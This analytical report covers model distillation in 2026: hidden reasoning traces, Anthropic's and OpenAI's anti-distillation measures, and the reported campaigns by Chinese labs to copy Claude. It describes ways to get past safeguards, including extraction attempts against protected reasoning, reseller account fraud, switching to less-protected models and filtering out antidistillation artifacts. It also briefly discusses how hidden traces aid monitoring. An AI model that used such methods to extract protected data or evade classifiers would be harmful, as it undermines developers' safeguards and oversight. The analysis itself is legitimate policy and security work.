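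A second useful measurement is the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and its general sale. For the models Anthropic has announced, the visible part of that delay fell from 63 days to zero. The public may now get new models sooner, or Anthropic may be keeping them secret until they are ready to sell. Outsiders can tell which only if developers publish the date they began using each model internally.

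## Hidden reasoning and what it costs a copying model

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' reasoning traces and show customers summaries instead. This withholds some of the best training material from competitors who want to distil the models. In tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, student models trained on summaries mostly did worse than those trained on full traces, but still learned a great deal.

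### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A student model learns from a teacher's text by predicting it one token at a time. For a question *x* and a text made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The student is better off when each token follows fairly easily from the ones before it.

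Suppose the question is 17 × 24. If the teacher's text is only "408", the student has to get from the question to the answer in one step, and memorising the answer may be easiest. If the text also contains 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, each step is easy to predict, and the same method works for other numbers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) also argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a student trained on reasoning traces learns how to break a problem into parts as well as what to answer. Traces of hard problems also include false starts and corrections, which show how to recover from a mistake.

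A summary gives the main steps but leaves out most of the small ones, so the student has to make larger leaps. It also tends to leave out the mistakes.

Developers had already withdrawn another useful output, the probabilities of the tokens a model had considered, which show a student model how close the alternatives were. Many services used to return these probabilities, but Libon and colleagues note that many providers have restricted them because they make copying easier.

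### From open traces to summaries

OpenAI hid its reasoning traces from the start, showing users only a model-written summary when it launched o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek showed the whole trace when it released R1 in January 2025, and it published the weights under a licence that allowed distillation. Google and Anthropic also showed full traces in their early reasoning models, but both switched to summaries in May 2025, Google with Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic with Claude 4.

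OpenAI still shows only summaries of its models' reasoning. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the hidden text "protected reasoning" and defines it as the model's internal record of working through a task. Developers who build on Claude receive its reasoning trace encrypted. They can't read it, but their software sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue its work.

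A company that publishes a model's weights cannot hide its reasoning traces, because the model generates them on the user's own computer. Anyone can therefore distil the best open-weight model using its full reasoning. Hiding traces protects only the abilities that closed models have and open-weight models lack. This makes little difference to a company well behind the open-weight frontier. It matters more to Moonshot and Z.ai, which are already at that frontier and can gain much only by distilling closed models.

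### Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.8

The clearest public measurement of what a copying model loses without the full reasoning comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026). The company compared student models trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 with student models trained on summaries of the reasoning. It tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix by changing the code. The students trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report.

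The difference of 8.6 points amounts to 43 of the 500 problems. The student trained on summaries failed 28.2% of the problems and the other student failed 19.6%, so hiding the traces led to 44% more failures. Chance in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain this, since the margin of error on the difference is only about five points, but that margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

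How much of the benefit of distillation is lost depends on how good the student was beforehand, which the two scores don't measure. If the student would have scored 60% without Claude's help, full traces added 20.4 points and summaries added 11.8, so a copier limited to summaries kept 58% of the benefit. If the student would have scored 70%, full traces added 10.4 points and summaries added 1.8, so the copier kept 17%.

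A rival could recover part of the 8.6-point loss in its finished model by using more compute for reinforcement learning (RL). A computer can grade a software fix by running the program's tests, so RL can train this skill without a teacher. Skills that are hard to grade automatically have no such substitute for the traces, so the effect of losing them could last longer.

### What reinforcement learning recovers

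OpenAI tested this directly in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. A teacher model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the reasoning summaries that users see and another on the full reasoning traces, then gave both a small amount of RL. Both students took two hacking tests, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs inside web browsers.

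The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). They are percentage scores at the largest reasoning budget in the test, about 520,000 tokens.

| Test and stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench, after RL | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
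| SEC-bench Pro, after RL | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

On both tests, the student with only summaries plus RL beat the student with full traces but no RL. Even a small amount of RL therefore helped more than access to the hidden reasoning. A rival with a strong RL programme can still make a good model without the traces.

But with the same RL, the student trained on full traces still outscored the one trained on summaries on both tests, and its lead on ExploitBench grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points. Traces may also make RL more efficient, because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Before RL, the student trained on summaries succeeded about once in 67 attempts on SEC-bench Pro, compared with about once in 8 for the student trained on full traces. Moonshot or Z.ai would use far more RL than OpenAI did here, and two stages of one experiment are too few to tell whether the difference would then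 shrink or grow.

The advantage of full traces also depended on how long the students could reason. After RL, with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the student trained on full traces scored 13.6%. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) also reports that, after RL, training on full traces led to higher scores than training on summaries at the largest budget and lower scores at small ones. One likely reason is that a student trained on long traces also writes long traces, so on a small budget it runs out of tokens before it finishes.

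Hidden reasoning should therefore hurt copiers most on long, difficult tasks. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this prediction, since the model was nearly three months further behind on a long simulated attack than on short hacking tasks. But less RL on long tasks would produce the same pattern, so the match is only suggestive.

Both experiments come from companies that sell closed models and benefit if others believe that hiding traces works. OpenAI published the low-budget result even though it weakens the company's case. It still concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of dangerous skills, because its student models learned from defensive work and became better at attack.

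### How Anthropic protects its traces

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the encrypted record of Claude's reasoning now works only in the unchanged conversation that produced it. The service returns an error if a developer's software has altered the earlier messages, instructions or tools. On several of the newest models, only the account that created a record, or a linked account, can use it. This account restriction also protects privacy, since a record may contain personal information and people sometimes share or leak transcripts. Older models, which have weaker safeguards, cannot read records from newer ones.

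Anthropic introduced the rule about unchanged conversations in stages. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, it covers every account.

A classifier also screens requests in two stages and blocks those that seem designed to obtain the hidden text. 许 reports that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, close to the standard of Anthropic's safeguards against help with biological weapons. Accounts that keep trying to obtain the text face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged customers for requests blocked by safeguards with error rates below 0.1%.

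Many honest customers' programs shorten a long conversation to save money or add a tool partway through a job, and some of these programs now need rewriting. Developers can tell the service to drop the affected reasoning record, but Claude then has to continue without it and may use many more tokens. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix and offers its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools. Keeping the record intact can also save money, because the service can reuse more of its earlier computation.

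Even with an error rate below 0.1%, a company that makes a million legitimate requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked, and it would pay for those too. If copying attempts are rare, a large share of the blocked requests may be legitimate. For example, if one request in 1,000 were an attempt to copy the model and the classifier caught 90% of these, an error rate of 0.1% would mean that slightly more than half of blocked requests were legitimate.

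Anthropic says it has also given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At Fable 5's original list prices, each trillion tokens would have brought in between $10 million and $50 million, depending on the mix of input and output, although distillers may have used cheaper models. Giving up this revenue suggests that Anthropic considers copying a serious threat.

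### What a fall of 90 to 99% means

Anthropic estimates that its new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%, though it describes the evidence as early. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now obtain 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the estimate would overstate the fall if a distiller had found a method that is harder to detect. The company also acknowledges that no highly sophisticated, persistent attack has yet tested the measures. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the methods common in mid-2026 have become much less productive, but it is only weak evidence about what a determined company could still achieve.

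A copier that lost 99% of the traces could still keep a considerable part of their benefit if it chose its questions well, because a student model usually learns more from the first examples than from later ones. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples when it distilled R1 into smaller models. If a copier's supply fell by the 90% to 99% that Anthropic gives, it would have between 8,000 and 80,000. It could also train on summaries and final answers.

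OpenAI measured its progress by having six AI models try to obtain protected reasoning, using only the information available to an outside customer and changing their approach as they went. 日本時事新聞 reports that attempts to obtain reasoning about an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The model and the safeguards both changed, so the safeguards may not account for all of the drop.

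These rates show how much more a copier would have to pay. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, the average cost of one trace is

*c* / *s*

By this formula, OpenAI's changes made a trace about 25 times more expensive in one case and 270 times in the other. This can make large-scale copying uneconomic, though still possible. OpenAI has not published how often its safeguards block legitimate requests by mistake, so outsiders cannot compare the effect on its customers with the effect on Anthropic's.

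A copier might also avoid these limits by switching to a less protected model. Anthropic warns of this and urges other developers and hosting companies to adopt similar defences. If one closed model of about the same ability remains easy to copy, Anthropic's measures will do little to slow diffusion. OpenAI's adoption of similar limits within six weeks therefore matters more than either company's figures, because it removed one of the best alternatives.

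### Altering traces instead of hiding them

Researchers have also tried to let users read a full trace while making it a poor teacher. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling. A model normally chooses each token at random according to a set of probabilities *p*. Under this method, the developer also keeps a small model that stands in for the copier's student, and uses it to estimate *d*, the amount by which training on each possible token would make a student worse. The teacher then chooses tokens with probabilities

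*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) · e^(*λd*(*y*))

The number *λ* sets the strength of the defence. When it is zero, the teacher writes normally. If two tokens are otherwise equally likely but *λd* is 0.7 higher for one, the teacher chooses that token about twice as often. These small changes are meant to keep the answer correct while making the text less useful for training a copying model.

The method also makes the teacher less accurate. In the range of settings that Libon and colleagues consider useful, students' accuracy falls by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%. Few paying customers would accept such a drop in the teacher's accuracy. Summaries avoid this problem because they do not change the model's reasoning or final answer.

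Measuring only the teacher's accuracy can also miss damage to its reasoning trace. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that antidistillation sampling sometimes makes a model switch languages in the middle of an English problem or write malformed fragments, while still reaching the right answer. The paper calls this "anti-distillation hacking" and argues that tests of any defence must check whether people can still read and use the reasoning. Its own method aims to keep the traces fluent while reducing their value as training data.

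Visible defects also weaken the defence, because a copier can find and remove them. Libon and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The copier collected one trace for each of 5,231 problems, as in the original evaluation of the defence. Deleting repetitive passages before training raised the student's accuracy significantly above the originally reported level across the useful range of settings. The copier needed no further access to the teacher and did not need to know how the defence worked.

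Libon and colleagues conclude that nobody can call a defence effective without saying what kind of copier it is supposed to stop. They describe a copier by three things:

(*Q*, *D*, *P*)

*Q* is the number of requests the copier can make, *D* is the number of different questions it has, and *P* describes what the service lets it send and receive. If *Q* is larger than *D*, the copier can ask the same question several times and keep the best trace. If *Q* is smaller, it has to choose which questions to ask. Earlier evaluations mostly assumed that the copier asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Allouah and colleagues (2026), whose work Libon and colleagues discuss, let the student give more weight to the traces it could learn most from, and found the defences much less effective.

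The framework also helps compare the companies' claims. Blocking accounts and limiting usage reduce *Q*, while encryption and summaries change *P*. Anthropic's estimate of 90 to 99% describes how these measures performed against the copiers it faced in 2026, who could adapt but had had only a few weeks to do so. Libon and colleagues point out that many defences in other areas of machine learning, including safeguards against jailbreaks, passed tests against fixed attackers but failed once attackers adapted.

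### Other reasons to hide traces

When OpenAI hid o1's traces in 2024, it gave copying as one reason, but its launch post also mentioned user experience and the ability to monitor the model. Raw traces can be long and confusing, and Libon and colleagues note that providers also use summaries to reduce delays.

Hiding reasoning traces can also help a developer monitor its model. A trace can reveal that a model is planning something harmful, but only if the developer has not trained the model to make its traces look acceptable. A company that shows raw traces to the public has a strong incentive to do this, because an offensive or embarrassing passage would reflect badly on its product. Hiding the traces weakens this incentive and gives the company a more accurate record of the model's reasoning.

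Developers also worry that copies will lack the original's safeguards. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites research showing that distilled models often lose their teacher's safety training. Anthropic made this a main argument in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), its February report on campaigns against Claude. The concern extends to models distilled from summaries, which also learn the teacher's skills without its classifiers.

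Companies have many reasons to hide reasoning traces, so the practice alone is weak evidence that diffusion is slowing. The restrictions introduced since August 2026 are stronger evidence because their stated purpose is to stop copying, and because they reduce developers' revenue and inconvenience customers, which a company concerned only with user experience would avoid.

When a model's reasoning is hidden, users lose a way to check what it is doing. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise AI agents. A trace is not always reliable, but it often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a user who sees this early may be able to prevent a destructive action. A summary is a poor replacement if it omits the crucial step or adds an error, and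 *Hiding in Plain Sight* lists both as known problems.

Outside researchers face the same difficulty. Without special access, they can study complete reasoning only in models that still show it, mostly open-weight ones. Their findings may not apply to the strongest closed models, where mistakes could do the most harm.

### When an effect would appear

OpenAI did not show o1's full reasoning, but other developers still caught up with the model. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after o1-preview, and had developed much of R1's ability through its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek might have finished sooner with OpenAI's reasoning traces.

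The restrictions of autumn 2026 are too recent to have had much effect on released models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, only 64 days behind the closed frontier. Anthropic had begun limiting new accounts nine weeks earlier, and older accounts could still use most of its models under the previous rules. Any developer that wanted Claude's traces for a November release had most of the year to collect them.

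If followers need about three months to train a model, those released from early 2027 onwards will be the first trained largely without such traces. The OpenAI experiment suggests that open-weight models should then fall further behind on long tasks that require a lot of reasoning, while their lag on short tasks changes little. If the lag grows equally on both, a shortage of chips or a sudden advance by the closed developers is a more likely cause than hidden reasoning.

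## Action against distillation: the 2026 campaigns against Claude

Hiding a model's reasoning makes each copied answer less useful. A developer can also try to stop the copying itself, and in 2026 Anthropic refused service, closed accounts and asked the government to punish the companies responsible. Even so, the copying it reported grew from 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's answer) in February to about 190 million in September. Researchers still disagree about how much those exchanges helped the companies that collected them.

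### What the terms forbid

The developers of the leading closed models forbid customers, including American companies, to train competing models on those models' outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, which used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Using text from GPT or Claude in the same way would have broken their developers' terms.

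For years the rule had little practical effect. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that academics and small developers worried about it in 2022 and 2023. No company took action against the smaller developers, and the worry faded.

Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer therefore breaks Anthropic's rules by using Claude at all, even if it never trains on the answers.

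These barriers have not kept Chinese customers out. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market of resellers who register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and relay requests so that Anthropic cannot see their origin. AI companies use these services, as do professors, students and programmers, sometimes paying 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because some of them sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers. A developer that buys these logs may never have had an Anthropic account, so Anthropic can close only the reseller's accounts.

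### From three companies to seven

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which can provide the scores used in RL.

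Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that already has the accounts and software for distillation can start distilling a new model almost immediately.

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes a memo that OpenAI sent to Congress on 12 February, in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. In June, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. It had counted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

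Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, named seven companies. The daily averages in the table are each September count divided by the length of its period.

| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
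| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | | |
| SenseTime | Not named | None given | | |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek, besides collecting training data, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The forwarded material included working passwords and police surveillance data, whose owners did not know that an American company was receiving it. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and to supply reasoning traces for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

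### More copying or better detection

The September counts add up to about twelve times the February total. The number of exchanges that a company reports, *R*, depends on the true number, *V*, and the share it detects, *d*:

*R* = *V* × *d*

If Anthropic had detected 5% of 320 million exchanges before February, it would have reported 16 million. If it then detected 60% of the same number, it would have reported about 190 million, even though copying had not grown. If the share it detected stayed the same, copying grew twelvefold.

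Anthropic almost certainly got better at detecting distillation. It strengthened its classifiers when it launched Fable 5, and it now tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation before acting against them. US agencies date Alibaba's distillation of Claude to late 2025, but Anthropic did not name Alibaba in February. If the agencies are right, Anthropic had either missed the campaign or not yet identified who was behind it.

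Copying probably grew too, since DeepSeek's count rose 80-fold even though the second count covers only two weeks. Better detection alone could explain this only if Anthropic had previously missed nearly everything DeepSeek did. Claude had also become more worth copying. Lambert pointed out in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than other models at working as an agent.

Anthropic could separate the two causes by running its current detection methods on old records, or by opening test accounts that behave like a copier's and seeing how many its systems catch. Comparing independent lists of suspects would also help. The US agencies named six companies in September, and five of them are among Anthropic's seven. If the two lists were independent, a standard method for estimating animal populations would put the total number of companies at about 7 × 6 / 5, or 8.4, compared with the eight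 on the combined lists. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy.

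The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of copying does not show how much of a finished model's ability came from it. A few billion copied tokens would be a tiny part of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. They could still matter a great deal, since Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model.

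The advisory also contains dates that cannot be right. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But three of the twelve came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, too early to have used most of the others, including Claude 3.7 (February), Claude Sonnet 4 (May) and Grok 4 (July). GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, as was "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies meant GPT-4o mini.

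An innocent explanation is that the agencies meant later versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek kept updating both models and released V3.2 in December 2025. If so, all twelve sources are possible, but the period must run to late 2025. The list would also provide little evidence about the original V3 and R1, whose low cost surprised the industry. That would weaken the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

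The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so training on its outputs extracts nothing that OpenAI restricts.

The copying may still have happened despite these errors. Anthropic has described several campaigns in detail, including their dates, their methods and the number of accounts involved. But the agencies published no underlying evidence, and nobody checked the list against release dates, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that only the agencies make.

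### The replies from China

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

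American companies also distil Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, while Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese developers. The ministry's reply does not address the fake accounts and stolen payment cards that Anthropic described, which would be fraudulent even if distillation is acceptable.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed reported the February accusations against them. Moonshot later gave a specific answer to one charge, that it had distilled Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5.

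### Whether Kimi K3 could have learned from Fable 5

The director of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distillation without publishing proof, according to *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper*. The agencies repeated the charge in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train a leading model.

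Fable 5 was available for only about 18 of the 37 days, because it was off sale from 12 June to 1 July. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a training run takes around three months, so Moonshot must have started training K3 before Fable 5 went on sale.

Moonshot could still have collected Fable 5's answers in time to add them near the end, and at an affordable price. At its average rate of 250,000 exchanges a day, it would have needed just over three days to collect 800,000, the number of samples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Even if all were output tokens at Fable 5's list price of $50 per million, the set would have cost between $400,000 and $1 million.

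Using the copied answers well would have been harder. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that such answers help most in an early stage of fine-tuning, when the model first learns how to reason in a new area, before long rounds of filtering, further fine-tuning and RL. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

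Anthropic's account supports Lambert more than the agencies. Its September report, which covers activity up to August, describes Moonshot's requests as going overwhelmingly to Opus models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Z.ai, which wanted the model's hacking skills. Z.ai gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their protections were weaker. Anthropic also rerouted suspected distillers' requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so some answers that a distiller saved as Fable's could have come from Opus.

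Opus is a much more plausible teacher for K3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally scored above Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks. A model that learned from Opus and then improved through its own RL could score in that range, but so could one that never used Claude. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) adds that developers in blind tests preferred K3 even to Fable 5 for building the visible parts of websites, which 18 days of copying can hardly explain. *On Kimi K3* calls the model "somewhat distilled" and guesses that it was about six months behind the closed frontier.

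### How much of the narrow lag comes from copying

Anthropic argued in February that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and therefore should not count as evidence that US chip controls have failed. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American policy institute SCSP, also treats distillation as a serious threat to the US lead. But it acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmark data cannot separate these from the effects of copying.

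SCSP's headline figure of 44.8 million exchanges adds Anthropic's 16 million from February to the 28.8 million from the June letter, so it leaves out the much larger September counts. Its chart of the gap between the best American and Chinese models is more informative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say Moonshot's campaign began in mid-2025 and Alibaba's and MiniMax's in late 2025, so the gap was widening as the reported copying spread. It might have widened further without the copying, but it had narrowed before most of the reported campaigns began.

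The sceptics agree that distillation is useful but doubt that Chinese developers depend on it. Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges in the February report totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training noticeably. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had only 20 billion. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and did not consider distillation crucial to any of the three developers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a frontier model's answers give a student model a good start in reasoning, but that stopping distillation would not greatly hamper Chinese developers.

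The September counts weaken the part of this case that rests on DeepSeek's low volume. If exchanges are as long as Lambert assumes, DeepSeek's 12.1 million would come to between 120 and 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion. These totals probably overstate the amount of useful text, since agents often resend the same long conversation with each request, but DeepSeek's volume is still too large to call negligible.

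Apart from his argument about volume, Lambert argues that copying matters less as RL accounts for more of a model's final ability. In RL a model learns from its own attempts, so a developer has to pay for the computing that produces them and can't substitute another model's answers. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of fully open models have struggled to use the newest models as teachers. OpenAI's experiment with student models only partly supports him, because the students with better copied data kept their lead after RL.

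A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose copying lets a company reach a given capability with *k* times less compute, and that its effective compute, counting both chips and better methods, grows by a factor of *g* each year. Without copying, the company would arrive later by

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

years. If *g* is 10 and copying saves a factor of 3, the delay is almost six months. If copying saves only 20%, so that *k* is 1.25, the delay is about one month. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is close to the first case, and Lambert's view is closer to the second. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind when its weights came out, so the first case would mean that copying had removed most of the lag.

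Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Anthropic sells a closed model and supports chip controls, while Lambert builds open models and relies on synthetic data himself.

### Evidence that could settle it

The most direct way to test how much the copied data improved a model's abilities would be to train the same model twice, once with the data and once without. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result. Outsiders have examined the models' answers and found that some Chinese models call themselves Claude and that K3's answers resemble Claude's. This is good evidence that the models were trained on some of Claude's text, but not of how much it improved their abilities, because a model can pick up a style or a name from a small amount of data.

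The restrictions of autumn 2026 offer a better test. Researchers could compare developers that relied heavily on Claude with similar ones that did not, before and after the restrictions. If *H* is the change in the heavy users' average time lag and *O* the change in the others', the effect of losing access is roughly

*H* − *O*

Subtracting *O* removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a sudden advance by the frontier companies. Comparing Chinese developers with American ones would not work well, because US chip restrictions affected only the Chinese group at about the same time. Comparing Chinese companies with each other would be fairer, but outsiders' main source for how much each one copied is Anthropic's counts, which are incomplete.

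The timing of one company's progress could also help show whether copying mattered. If Z.ai's models stopped improving at skills that Anthropic now guards closely but kept improving at mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically during RL, copying was probably important for the guarded skills.

### What enforcement has followed

Anthropic has mainly responded by banning accounts, but when it banned a group of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now also asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, though Uren describes intermediaries who recruit people in poor countries to pass these checks in person. The limits on reasoning traces that Anthropic tightened in the autumn are more effective, because they reduce what a copier gets from accounts that remain open.

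Anthropic also shares technical signs of copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In an April memo, the White House promised to help share this information, to develop best practices and to "explore" ways of holding foreign companies accountable. Uren found these promises underwhelming. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and competition around it, in line with American interests.

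In September the agencies recommended that companies watch for copying, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a copier's training data without revealing that the company had detected the copying. Honest customers whom a classifier wrongly suspects would also get worse results, with no error message to explain why.

Washington has been reluctant to impose sanctions. In June the Commerce Department was preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back to avoid inflaming tensions with Beijing. The listing would have punished DeepSeek for military links, not distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning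 Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) confirmed in mid-October that none of the open-weight developers had been listed over distillation and that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on it.

Members of Congress have proposed bills on distillation, but *The Distillation Panic* (Lambert, 2026) objected in May that these bills and a planned executive order confused ordinary training with fraud and put American companies that build on Chinese models at risk. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Anthropic listed no lawsuit among its countermeasures in September. It had suggested to lawmakers that American regulators could act against Alibaba because Alibaba's shares trade in New York.

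### The first reported delay

In late November, two people familiar with Z.ai's plans said the company had missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 that month. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person expected a new US rule on overseas computing power to delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

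This is the most direct evidence so far that action against distillation has slowed a competitor. It rests on one anonymous source, who blamed the safeguards only in part, and developers of very large models often miss deadlines for ordinary technical reasons. Z.ai also has a reason to blame others. But the timing is consistent with the source's account, since Anthropic's limits on new accounts began at the end of August and GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, would have needed its fine-tuning data in the autumn.

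Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude show that a large company can find it useful too. If the prediction is right, the restrictions will most affect independent developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which built the best open-weight models of 2026.

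Z.ai has already partly worked around the delay. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the new model match others three to four times its size.

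## US export controls on AI chips and China's supply of compute

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits how much computing power data centres outside China can rent to Chinese companies. Z.ai's source expected it to delay GLM-5.5. The rule is the latest in a series of export controls that began in October 2022 and have probably held down China's supply of compute. Chinese developers have still kept their best models within months of the frontier, partly by using American chips rented abroad or smuggled into China.

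### What the controls restrict

The controls cover AI chips, the fast memory attached to them and the machines used to make both. US regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = *T* × *b*

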